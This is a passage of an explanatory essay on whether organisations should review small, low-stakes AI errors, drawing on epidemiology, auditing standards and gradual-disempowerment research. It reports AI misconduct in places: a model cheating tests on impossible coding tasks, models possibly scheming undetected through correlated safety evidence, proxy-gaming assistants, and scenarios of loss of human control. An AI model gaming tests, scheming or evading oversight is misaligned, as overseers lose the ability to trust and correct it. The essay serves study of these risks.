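Christiano's argument requires feedback on the decisions the system actually makes. If the organisation in the running example ranks outputs by stake, all its reviewers' feedback comes from the high-stakes outputs. Training on corrected foreclosure letters might also improve the address notices, but nobody would know, and a fault that occurs only in the notices could persist indefinitely. The delay k would then have no limit, so the bound would offer no protection however small ρ was.

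Complaints would provide some feedback, but from a skewed set of cases. If only underpaid households complain, the benefits office will correct underpayments but not overpayments. A model retrained on those corrections could learn to overpay.

The people giving the feedback must also be able to recognise faults. One commenter on Christiano's argument noted that continual retraining means the model doesn't have to generalise far to unfamiliar cases, but only because the training signal has to be right about those cases instead. A reviewer who notices a $10 error in a letter and approves it anyway could do more damage when the feedback is used for training than in an ordinary review log, because the approval may teach the next version of the model to repeat the error. Christiano acknowledged that some decisions depend on facts that emerge only years later, so nobody can calculate their true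 value in time for training. He therefore settled for a system that does as well as an aligned one by the best estimate available at the time.

Finally, correction has to come before the damage is irreversible. An insurer can refund an overcharge a month later. But if a vague summary leads a council to give an older woman too little home care, and she has a bad fall before anyone spots the pattern, improving the model will not undo her injury.

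An organisation can meet the first of these conditions, feedback, at modest cost. Suppose it moves 299 of its 2,000 reviews from large outputs to randomly chosen small ones. Each small output then has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of review, but the organisation has a 95% chance each month of seeing a fault that affects 1% of small outputs. At the error rates assumed earlier, the errors that the 299 reviews would otherwise have corrected cost about $2,930 a month. The fault costs $99,000 a month, so the change would pay for itself even if removing the fault saved only one month's losses, provided there was more than about a 3% chance that such a fault existed and could be fixed once found.

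Large outputs would still get 1,701 reviews, enough to find about 17 errors a month. Arthurs, who favours risk-based review, also wants baseline checking, with more after a model change or a rise in complaints. He adds that an organisation that cuts review because a process has proved reliable should be able to show the evidence, which it can't do for a class of outputs it never samples.

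## The case that small errors must be judged together

People who favour concentrating review compare the value of checking one large output with the value of checking one small one. Those who think this is the wrong comparison would first ask how much harm a whole class of outputs does, such as all the address notices an organisation sends in a month, and only then how much attention one notice deserves. The idea is much older than AI, and one of its clearest statements comes from medicine.

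### Many people at small risk

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways of preventing disease. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or a public health programme can lower everyone's risk slightly. Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show how many cases the high-risk approach can miss. The table combines his five age groups into three.

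| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30 to 39 | 21% | 36% | about 1.9 |
| 40 and over | 1% | 13% | about 14 |

Mothers of 40 or over were about 20 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with the condition. But there were so many mothers under 30 that they had half of all the babies with it. Mothers of 40 or over had 13%, so a programme that tested only them would have missed 87% of cases. Rose wrote that this pattern seemed to be common.

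Every case in the table is the same condition, so counting them is straightforward. Errors in letters are harder to add up. If the organisation bears the loss, 9,900 errors of $10 cost it as much as 100 errors of $990. If customers bear it, the same total may cause different amounts of hardship. A household that loses $990 may miss its rent, while 99 households that lose $10 each may barely notice. Someone can accept that difference and still hold that the small losses count for something, which means their total has to be examined before they are dismissed.

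Rose also explained why a cause that affects everyone is hard to find. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the two groups. He gave a real example from Scotland, where the public water supply is soft everywhere. Studies within Scotland found no relation between soft water and deaths from heart disease, but studies across the whole UK found a clear one. Likewise, if an AI system slants every letter in the same way, reviewers who compare the letters only with each other won't find an odd one out. They need to compare them with letters from another source, perhaps another model or the staff who used to write them.

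Rose also saw drawbacks in treating whole populations. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which he called the prevention paradox, so patients and doctors feel little motivation. A manager looking at ten $10 errors likewise has little motivation to fix them. Mass measures can also do harm on a large scale. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Someone who corrects the prompt behind 990,000 letters takes a similar risk, because any new mistake could reach all of them.

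### Decisions that nobody makes as a whole

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in his essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers who drove or flew chose sensibly for each trip, but together they deprived the railway of the fares it needed to survive, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the service.

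Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general version of the argument. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into a large outcome X, they might have voted against X had they been asked. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose.

A manager who closes ten $10 tickets is in much the same position as the travellers. For each ticket, she decides whether one small error is worth an engineer's afternoon, and she may be right to say no every time. But she never decides whether the organisation should keep losing $99,000 a month. Living Economics, an economics website, summarises the remedy as offering people all the feasible alternatives in one large choice. For the manager, that would mean seeing the projected monthly loss beside the cost of a repair.

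Kahn's argument also applies when no single decision is wrong. The travellers made no mistakes that a reviewer could have corrected. Similarly, a reviewer might reasonably approve a care summary that is slightly vague about a woman's health, even though the council would never have chosen to be vaguer about women in general.

### How auditors add up small errors

Auditors have turned this way of thinking into a rule in the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), which the regulator updated in September 2025. The standard covers what auditors do with misstatements they have found. Its central term is "material", which means large or important enough to influence people who rely on the accounts.

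An auditor must keep a running list of all misstatements that aren't "clearly trivial" and ask management to correct them. The auditor then decides whether the uncorrected ones are material, individually or in aggregate. If many small misstatements remain uncorrected, the auditor may report their number and total effect to the company's board instead of describing each. The auditor also asks management to state in writing whether it believes the uncorrected misstatements are immaterial, both individually and in aggregate.

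The auditor must also consider whether one error is a sign of others. A misstatement may come from a breakdown in the company's controls, or from a bad assumption that staff have applied widely. If there may be more errors of the same kind, and the total could be material, the auditor has to consider changing the audit plan. The auditor can ask management to examine the whole class of transactions, find the cause and work out the actual amount of the misstatement. After management makes its corrections, the auditor tests again for remaining errors. If a benefits office following this procedure found a misread lodger rule in one letter, it would search for every letter that used the rule, because correcting only the first would leave thousands of others wrong.

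Errors found in a sample go into the assessment at their projected size. In the running example, the ten errors that reviewers find would count as $99,000, not $100.

The list carries over from one year to the next, because small errors left uncorrected in earlier periods can have a material effect on the current one. Auditors must also be careful about letting errors offset each other. A company that materially overstates its revenue has materially wrong accounts, even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit.

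Some misstatements, such as a misleading description of an accounting policy, have no amount. Auditors cannot add these together, but they must still consider them collectively, for instance by asking whether they are persistent or whether several concern the same matter. An organisation could treat vague or flattering AI outputs the same way. A reviewer cannot put a dollar figure on the phrase "health complications", but could collect 200 such phrases and check whether most of them describe women.

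### Why "clearly trivial" applies to the total

The exemption for clearly trivial errors would defeat the rule if auditors applied it to each error separately. An error left off the list is not counted in any later total, so a company could lose any amount of money in $10 errors without the auditor having to add them up.

The standard therefore exempts only clearly trivial errors. These must be inconsequential both individually and in aggregate, and either of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material errors or of a wholly different nature. If there is any doubt, the auditor must treat the error as not clearly trivial. An auditor may set a dollar amount below which errors stay off the list, but only if their total clearly would not matter, and must document that amount. An error below that amount still goes on the list if its nature or circumstances make it important.

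Suppose the organisation in the running example regards a monthly loss of $50,000 as material and a loss of up to a tenth of that, $5,000, as clearly trivial. The small outputs contain 9,900 errors a month, so it could ignore individual errors of up to about 50 cents. A $10 error is about 20 times that limit, although nobody would worry about it on its own.

Auditors set materiality for readers of the accounts, who mostly care about the company's finances. A large bank could conclude that $99,000 a month makes no difference to its accounts, even if the money came from overcharging customers. An organisation that applies this rule to AI outputs has to decide whose losses to add up and how much those people can lose before it matters.

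### Harm that builds up through use

The harm from wrong letters is easy enough to add up, but Li and colleagues are concerned with harm that may not be present in any single output, such as a user's growing reliance on an assistant that always agrees. They argue that people underestimate such harm, a claim they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, and give three reasons why.

Gradual harms are harder to notice than dangerous answers. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but if a user slowly becomes less willing to consider other people's views, there may be nothing comparable to show. The cause is also hard to establish. If someone grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be making him lonely, he may be using it because he is lonely, or both may be true. The harm is hard to measure too, because a study of people has to choose an outcome, a starting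 point and a length of time, whereas a test of single answers can have a clear right and wrong. Averages can also hide differences between people. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better moods for some teenagers and worse moods for others, while many showed little or no relation.

These reasons explain why people could miss a real harm, but they would be just as true if the harm did not exist. Li and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and make clear that they do not assume repeated use of AI is harmful. They argue that harms shouldn't receive less serious attention just because they are harder to see.

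The experiments that Li and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, three weeks of repeated interaction with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In another, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment did not significantly affect the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more fared worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause, since they chose it themselves. Li and colleagues also mention research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

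The important difference between their account and the auditor's is that an auditor can total errors in any order, while the effect of a conversation may depend on what came before. A claim can become more believable with repetition, and details that a user shared for separate purposes can reveal much more when combined. A good answer may also undo the damage of an earlier bad one. A simple count of poor answers could therefore understate or overstate the harm.

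### When output grows faster than accuracy

Totals matter most when volume is changing, because the number of errors is the number of outputs multiplied by the share that are wrong. In *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to a review agency triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. To keep harmful approvals level, the agency would have to cut its error rate by two-thirds.

The review log may show fewer errors even as the total loss grows. Suppose the small outputs in the running example triple to 2,970,000 a month while their error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Errors rise from 9,900 to 14,850, and the monthly loss rises from $99,000 to $148,500. But if reviewers still read 1,000 small outputs, they now find five errors on average instead of ten. Anyone who judges the system by that count will think it has become twice as good. Projecting the count to all small outputs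 corrects this, because each error found now represents 2,970 errors instead of 990.

To state the general problem, *Flow-by-Flow* adds d, the chance that reviewers detect an error. An institution sees and learns from V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) go undetected. If volume outgrows the time available for review, reviewers must skip some items or read each less carefully, which lowers d. The paper also cites a study of medical summaries written by language models, which reported invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. Errors at those rates can go unnoticed in individual summaries but accumulate with heavy use.

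Higher volume usually brings more benefit too. A benefits office that handles three times as many claims may make half as many mistakes per claim and help three times as many people, and few of those people would want it to go back. *Flow-by-Flow* makes its argument about absolute numbers for fields in which one error can cause severe or irreversible harm, such as patent examination and litigation, and its model rests on assumed growth rates. It therefore gives little support for limiting an organisation's $10 letters. But the total number of errors still determines how much a repair is worth. Fixing a shared fault takes about the same work whether it affects 9,900 letters or 14,850, and the second repair saves 50% more.

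*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

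Code quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because something went wrong, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. If AI had been filling the codebase with obvious faults, that share should have risen. Developers did fix bugs more often after submitting AI-written changes, but they also added new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so the extra fixes probably reflect how busy they were.

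He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before, but also 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts per change had therefore fallen by about 22%, but they would have had to fall by 44% to keep the number of reverts level. This is a milder version of the review agency's problem. The evidence is not strong, because the rise in reverts when developers first adopted AI is not statistically significant after controlling for the calendar month. Bug fixes rose faster than output, to 2.6 times their earlier level, but the data do not show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

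Reverts are also a poor measure of small errors. Developers undo a change that breaks the product, but they are unlikely to undo one that makes an error message slightly more confusing. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in serious failures, but weak evidence about the harm from small errors.

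The fall in human review may not be typical either, since it occurred at one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady throughout the period. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very active contributors and not from a general habit of accepting AI code without human review.

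### Where the adding up can stop

One objection is that almost any error matters if it happens often enough. If small errors deserve attention because of their total harm, every class of outputs seems to need review, and the organisation is back to checking everything.

Regulators who rank firms by risk face a similar difficulty. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, observe that regulators tend to begin with the highest risks, although low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they regulate. They ask why regulators need to address these low risks, and use published research and surveys to classify strategies for doing so. These strategies weaken the objection, because a regulator can pay some attention to low-risk firms without inspecting all of them. An organisation can likewise monitor its low-stakes outputs without reading each one, perhaps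 by checking a random sample every month or searching automatically for one known mistake.

Li and colleagues respond to a related complaint, that studying people over months is costly and could delay useful products. They propose matching the evidence required to what the product claims to do, so a tool for one isolated task would need less study than an assistant that gives someone personal advice for years.

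The auditors' test sets a more definite limit. Suppose the organisation also generates 20,000 email subject lines a month, each with a stake of ten cents. Their total stake is $2,000, so even if every one were wrong, the loss would stay below the $5,000 that the organisation treats as clearly trivial. The organisation doesn't need to review any class this small or estimate its error rate.

The limit holds only if the organisation draws its classes honestly. It could divide its 990,000 small outputs into 2,000 classes of 495, each with a total stake of $4,950, and declare every class clearly trivial. The total stake would still be $9.9 million. The exempt classes must therefore pass the test together as well as separately, just as individual errors must. It also makes sense to keep outputs that share a prompt or a model in the same class, since one fault could affect them all.

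A large class can also qualify for exemption if its error rate is low enough, but showing this requires many reviews. For errors in the 990,000 small outputs to cost less than $5,000 a month, fewer than 500 outputs can be wrong, or about one in 2,000. An organisation would need roughly 5,900 random reviews without a single error to be 95% confident of that. At 1,000 reviews a month, this would take six months, and a model update during that time could make the earlier reviews useless as evidence.

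## The view that accumulated small harms can end in loss of human control

Researchers who fear a gradual loss of human control argue that small harms from AI could make people less able to correct the systems they rely on. An organisation that adds up the losses from its low-stakes AI outputs may overlook this effect and conclude that the outputs don't matter, because its total includes only losses that someone can trace to an output.

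These researchers disagree about what accumulates. It could be a gap between what AI systems measure and what people want, growing fragility in power grids, markets and public trust, or institutions' growing independence from the people they exist to serve. Reviewing outputs would help a lot with some of these problems and hardly at all with others.

### Pursuing what is easy to measure

In 2019, two years before his low-stakes argument, Christiano described a future in which AI systems become ever better at reaching measurable goals, while goals that nobody can measure are served less well. In his example, a system built to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, the system would have to understand what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it, which no quick experiment can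 show. Machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so it is much better suited to persuading Bob than to advising him.

In Christiano's scenario, the trouble starts when organisations give AI systems a measurable stand-in for the real goal. One reader of the scenario imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report form longer. At first, people notice such tricks and either forbid them or choose a better measure. As AI takes over more of the economy, these fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so people delegate them to AI systems that are also given measurable targets. Eventually, any large reform has to overcome millions of systems still optimising for the old targets.

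In Christiano's scenario, people would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. He did not expect a moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. He did not consider this the most likely future, and his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

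Output review could expose the problem early. The longer crime form is itself an output, and a reviewer would approve it if they asked only whether it reduced reported crime, but reject it if they asked whether it reduced crime itself. Similarly, if a benefits office rewards its phone assistant for keeping calls short, the assistant may learn to discourage people from claiming benefits. Each call might sound polite and accurate, but the office could detect this by picking calls at random and asking the callers a month later whether they had received the money they were due.

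Sampling stops helping once people can no longer tell whether an output serves their interests, because reviewers would approve the faulty outputs they inspect.

### Weakening a society until a shock breaks it

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by one extremely capable AI system with a slower route to disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

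Different AI systems initially disrupt different parts of society. The effects spread to connected parts and reinforce one another where they meet. As they build up, society becomes less able to repair itself, so each new disruption is more likely to cause further harm. Eventually, even a modest shock can set off failures that spread from one part of society to the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made people doubt what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Attempts to restore order fail because hardly anyone trusts official information. AI errors that used to be minor spread into hospitals and communications. Governments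 are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A simpler hypothetical example shows why such a process is hard to see in outputs. Suppose an electricity company has enough spare capacity and trained staff to absorb 100 units of disruption. Faults in its AI systems use up three units a month, and repairs restore two. In the first year, the company could survive a shock of 30 units. After six years it has only 28 units left, and the same shock would overwhelm it. But a reviewer who measured the damage from AI faults would find the same three units every month.

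Reviewers could catch many of the initial disruptions in Kasirzadeh's account, because a faked video or a discriminatory profile is a faulty output. But they couldn't tell from those outputs how the disruptions combine or how much resilience society has left. The stake scores would also go out of date, since a fault that causes $10 of harm in a robust society might cause far more in a fragile one. And each organisation sees only its own outputs. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

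### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that doesn't require any faulty outputs. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to fund schools, and one whose soldiers come from the general population has a reason not to treat it too badly.

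AI could remove institutions' need for human work. Firms that replace staff with cheaper and faster systems would outcompete those that don't, and states would face similar pressure from rivals. As institutions came to rely less on people's work, they would have less reason to provide what people want. People would also find it harder to influence institutions deliberately. For example, a strike achieves little when the factory can run without the strikers.

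As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes and can therefore act more independently of their citizens. The precedent is useful but limited, because these states still need people to run their ministries and armies.

Attempts to solve the problem in one place may worsen it elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. People can then afford what they need, but they come to depend on the state for money while the state stops depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of further automation.

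In the milder outcome they describe, people might be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is growing.

None of the steps this argument describes would show up as an error in a sample of outputs. For example, a tax authority's AI could assess every return correctly while the authority became less dependent on human staff and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its operators asked.

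Culture is a partial exception. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from those posts, and models from other companies adopted the persona after a few lines of prompting. A reviewer could recognise Sydney in a sample of answers, and companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the persona from appearing. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small and use the case to show how a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

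### What a check of every output would miss

Suppose the organisation in the running example reviewed all one million of its monthly outputs and every one was correct. It would estimate its loss from errors at zero. But if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it might be unable to operate for a week without the model, or to refuse a price increase from the supplier.

Reviewing more outputs can't show how long an office could manage without its model, because sampling estimates only totals and averages of properties of individual outputs, such as the loss each one causes. The office would learn more by switching the model off for a day and counting how many letters the staff can still produce. Managers could also check how many people know the rules well enough to overrule the model, and whether anyone has done so recently.

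Harms such as growing reliance on a flattering assistant are only partly visible in its outputs, so reviewers would have to track its users over time to find them. An AI system might also spread small faults deliberately, but none of the three accounts depends on this.

### Ten papers and one safety assessment

Errors that seem small in separate outputs can also lead to one very consequential decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI model is safe. Their results feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its successor.

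The paper gives no figures for its example of ten studies that rest on the same assumption, but a hypothetical calculation shows how much that assumption could matter.

Suppose the assessors begin with a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a test, and the model passes all ten. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes each test half the time if a certain theory of AI behaviour is right, and every time if the theory is wrong. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. Each paper correctly gives a scheming model a 55% chance of passing its test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55).

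If q is the chance that a scheming model passes all ten tests, the remaining chance of scheming is 0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 0.8). Assessors who treat the papers as independent raise 0.55 to the tenth power, get a q of about 1 in 395, and conclude that the chance of scheming is about 1 in 1,600.

But the theory is right or wrong for all ten tests at once, so q is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or just over 10%. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, nearly 40 times what the assessors believe, even though no paper contains an error. Ninety more tests based on the same theory would still leave the chance at about 1 in 41.

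Under consequence-weighted review, a person would certainly check the overall assessment but might not check any of the ten papers, since each is only a modest piece of evidence. A reviewer who did read one would find a correct result with its uncertainty honestly stated. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the assumptions of all ten papers and notice the same theory in each.

This is possible when the shared assumption is explicit, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that many connections won't be explicit. The agents may share training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods. Uncertainties can also be linked across a group of papers even when no two uncertainties are correlated. These links can change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out may fail at once.

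An agent could pick out the few most important papers for people to check thoroughly. The assessors would then have fewer connections to work out, but they would have to trust the agent's choice. Alternatively, an agent could produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved.

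In most research, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Here, developers may discover a mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous model, so they can't rely on the easy, repeated correction that Christiano's low-stakes argument requires.

The paper relies on argument and reports no safety assessment that failed in this way. One of its examples of errors in current AI work is that Claude Opus 4.7 by default tries to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, according to its developer, Anthropic. Testers caught that behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often errors go undetected or how many share a cause. The calculation above also depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the theory had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, treating the tests as independent would do little harm.

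### Three objections to Christiano's scenario

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post by Grue_Slinky on the forum LessWrong, raises three objections to Christiano's scenario but doesn't claim that any is decisive. One is that people have coped with powerful methods for pursuing measurable goals before. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems and later used it to plan his own diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

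A commenter replied that Dantzig was free to ignore the advice. A system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone sees what it decided, and its mistakes may be much less obvious than a recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar. Another commenter said that the scenario applies only when AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, so there is hardly any historical precedent. That is a fair answer, but a scenario that applies only at that stage is difficult to test before it is too late.

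Grue_Slinky also objected that the problem should have begun to appear before AI became very advanced, and saw no particular evidence of it at the end of the 2010s. One commenter replied by pointing to concerns about unfair AI classifiers, since fairness is hard to measure. Another quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who blamed social media algorithms for changing users' views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and click more reliably. The quotation came with a note that, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Facebook had changed this some time ago. If both men are right, the case supports Christiano's account of how the problem starts but counts against the idea that people can't correct it. The objection is also somewhat weaker now, because organisations give AI far more work than they did then.

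The last objection is that Christiano had no clear reason to single out ease of measurement. AI also does better where there is plenty of data, and it has been weak at working out causes, so one could tell equally worrying stories about those differences. A commenter answered that further progress will probably remove most of the other weaknesses. The commenter also expected AI to learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure, but thought this improvement was the most likely to fail. The exchange contains no evidence that would settle these predictions.

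### Whether people would fight back

A different objection to the accounts of fragility and dependence is that people would resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would limit them. In the electricity example, the managers might notice that the reserve was falling and hire enough staff to restore three units a month instead of two. The reserve would then stop shrinking.

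Jedlička points out that disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil training data, and workers in the creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

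Jedlička also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, China's ruling party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These differences make a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely. He expects AI to divide societies as well, with some people defending the industry they work for and others rebelling against it. He thinks the expectation of extremely advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval that changes or stops its development.

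Jedlička goes too far in saying that the two accounts leave out all restraining feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and a declining capacity for self-correction is one of her main steps. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protests, strikes and soldiers who refuse orders, and argue that AI would weaken each of these checks. For example, a state with automated police and surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressed revolts may strengthen the existing order. But he is right that both works contain little about organised opposition while people still have the power to make it effective.

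Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for doubt in "AI as Normal Technology". They see AI as one more technology that institutions can adapt to. On this view, a benefits office that found its assistant was discouraging claims would change the targets, and a government that lost income tax revenue would find other ways to stay accountable to voters.

The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about why institutions adapted in the past. If voters, courts and a free press were enough to make them adapt, the same pressures can probably do so again. But if institutions adapted because they could not function without workers and taxpayers, their past record is poor evidence that they will adapt to a technology that could replace both. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because institutions have always needed people.

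### Whether people could undo the damage

One argument for leaving small errors unreviewed is that an organisation can usually correct them later. But even if it can correct each error, it may not be able to reverse what the errors lead to. For example, a benefits office can refund every household its model overcharged, but if it dismissed its experienced caseworkers ten years ago, it can't quickly get their knowledge back.

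Kasirzadeh argues that people can repair the damage until a shock exceeds their reserves. She responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but much weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since most economies did.

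Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible because people would need the influence they had lost to reverse it. Past regimes that took away property and rights still depended on human labour and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic needs. An automated state might not depend on people in this way. Jedlička's point about differences between countries matters here because a country that kept people in important roles could show others what they had lost and help them recover it. Such a country might not hold out, though, because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be at a disadvantage against more automated rivals.

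Christiano later wrote that measurement failures become permanent mainly through AI systems that seek power, which suggests that bad targets alone may be repairable. One commenter on the 2019 scenario doubted that a half-controlled world would last long. The commenter argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to fix things like manipulative news feeds, while people who could no longer fix them would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the gradual phase might look brief to an observer. If so, a government that relied on annual statistics might have only one or two chances to notice it.

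People can also get stuck with a technology without any AI system resisting them. Once many organisations have built their routines around it, switching becomes expensive, even to a better one. Jedlička compares this with railway gauges (the distance between the rails), where an 1846 British law and the outcome of the American Civil War settled choices that shaped whole railway networks. The comparison shows how an early decision can last, but a standard that most people are content with is a much smaller problem than an institution that has stopped serving them.

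### What would count as evidence

Christiano's scenario includes rising incomes and falling crime figures, so those trends can't refute it. A better test would compare the measure an AI system is trained to improve with another that played no part in its training. For example, the benefits office could compare its assistant's call times with what randomly chosen claimants say in interviews. The scenario would gain support if such gaps widened in many organisations and each new target failed sooner than the last, and lose support if organisations kept closing the gaps as they handed more work to AI.

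Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends less on the number of AI incidents than on how well societies recover from them. If societies took longer to recover from power cuts, cyberattacks and market falls of similar size as AI use grew, and these shocks spread more often between sectors, that would suggest declining reserves. Steady or shorter recovery times would count against the hypothesis. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a society is close to collapse, and proposes simulations to refine the hypothesis. Simulations can show that collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but showing that it is likely also requires data on real recoveries.

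The safety-assessment argument is easier to test, because researchers can use questions whose answers they already know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes asking AI agents to make predictions about sets of related events, to see whether they combine connected evidence correctly. It also proposes planting errors in a collection of research papers and recording which errors reviewers miss. If agents and reviewers did well on realistic versions of both tests, there would be less reason to fear a confident but badly mistaken assessment.

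Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for instance through the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, or the amount of AI spending that no person supervises. They note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. A lasting fall in that share would support their claim that AI can make the economy less dependent on people, but it would not show that institutions had become less responsive as a result. To test that, researchers would have to compare countries or regions and see whether governments that need fewer workers and taxpayers also respond less to what voters want. If labour's share fell sharply in several democracies and their governments remained just as responsive for decades, the argument's central link would look weak.

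## Whether errors in AI outputs cancel out or point the same way

Suppose the 990,000 low-stakes outputs in the running example are benefit letters, and 1% of them set a payment that is $10 wrong. If about half of these errors are overpayments and half are underpayments, they nearly cancel out in the office's budget. If they are all overpayments, the office loses $99,000 a month.

The three views of small errors differ partly over whether the errors more typically cancel out or point the same way. People who want to concentrate review on high-stakes outputs can tolerate many small random errors, because these largely offset one another. The case for judging small errors together is strongest when they point the same way. The fear of a gradual loss of control also depends partly on direction, because faults that push institutions in different directions are less likely to add up to a general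 decline.

When errors cancel out, totals and averages stay accurate, but individual people still get wrong results. A household that receives $10 too little is no better off because another receives $10 too much. Some errors, such as wrong branch addresses, have no opposite and so cannot cancel out.

### How a weak correlation prevents cancelling

If the errors in N outputs are independent and average zero, the standard deviation of their total is σ × √N, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one output. In the benefits example, one letter in 100 is wrong by $10, so the variance is 0.01 × 10² = 1 and σ is $1. The total is therefore typically wrong by about $995, although the individual errors add up to $99,000 if we ignore their direction.

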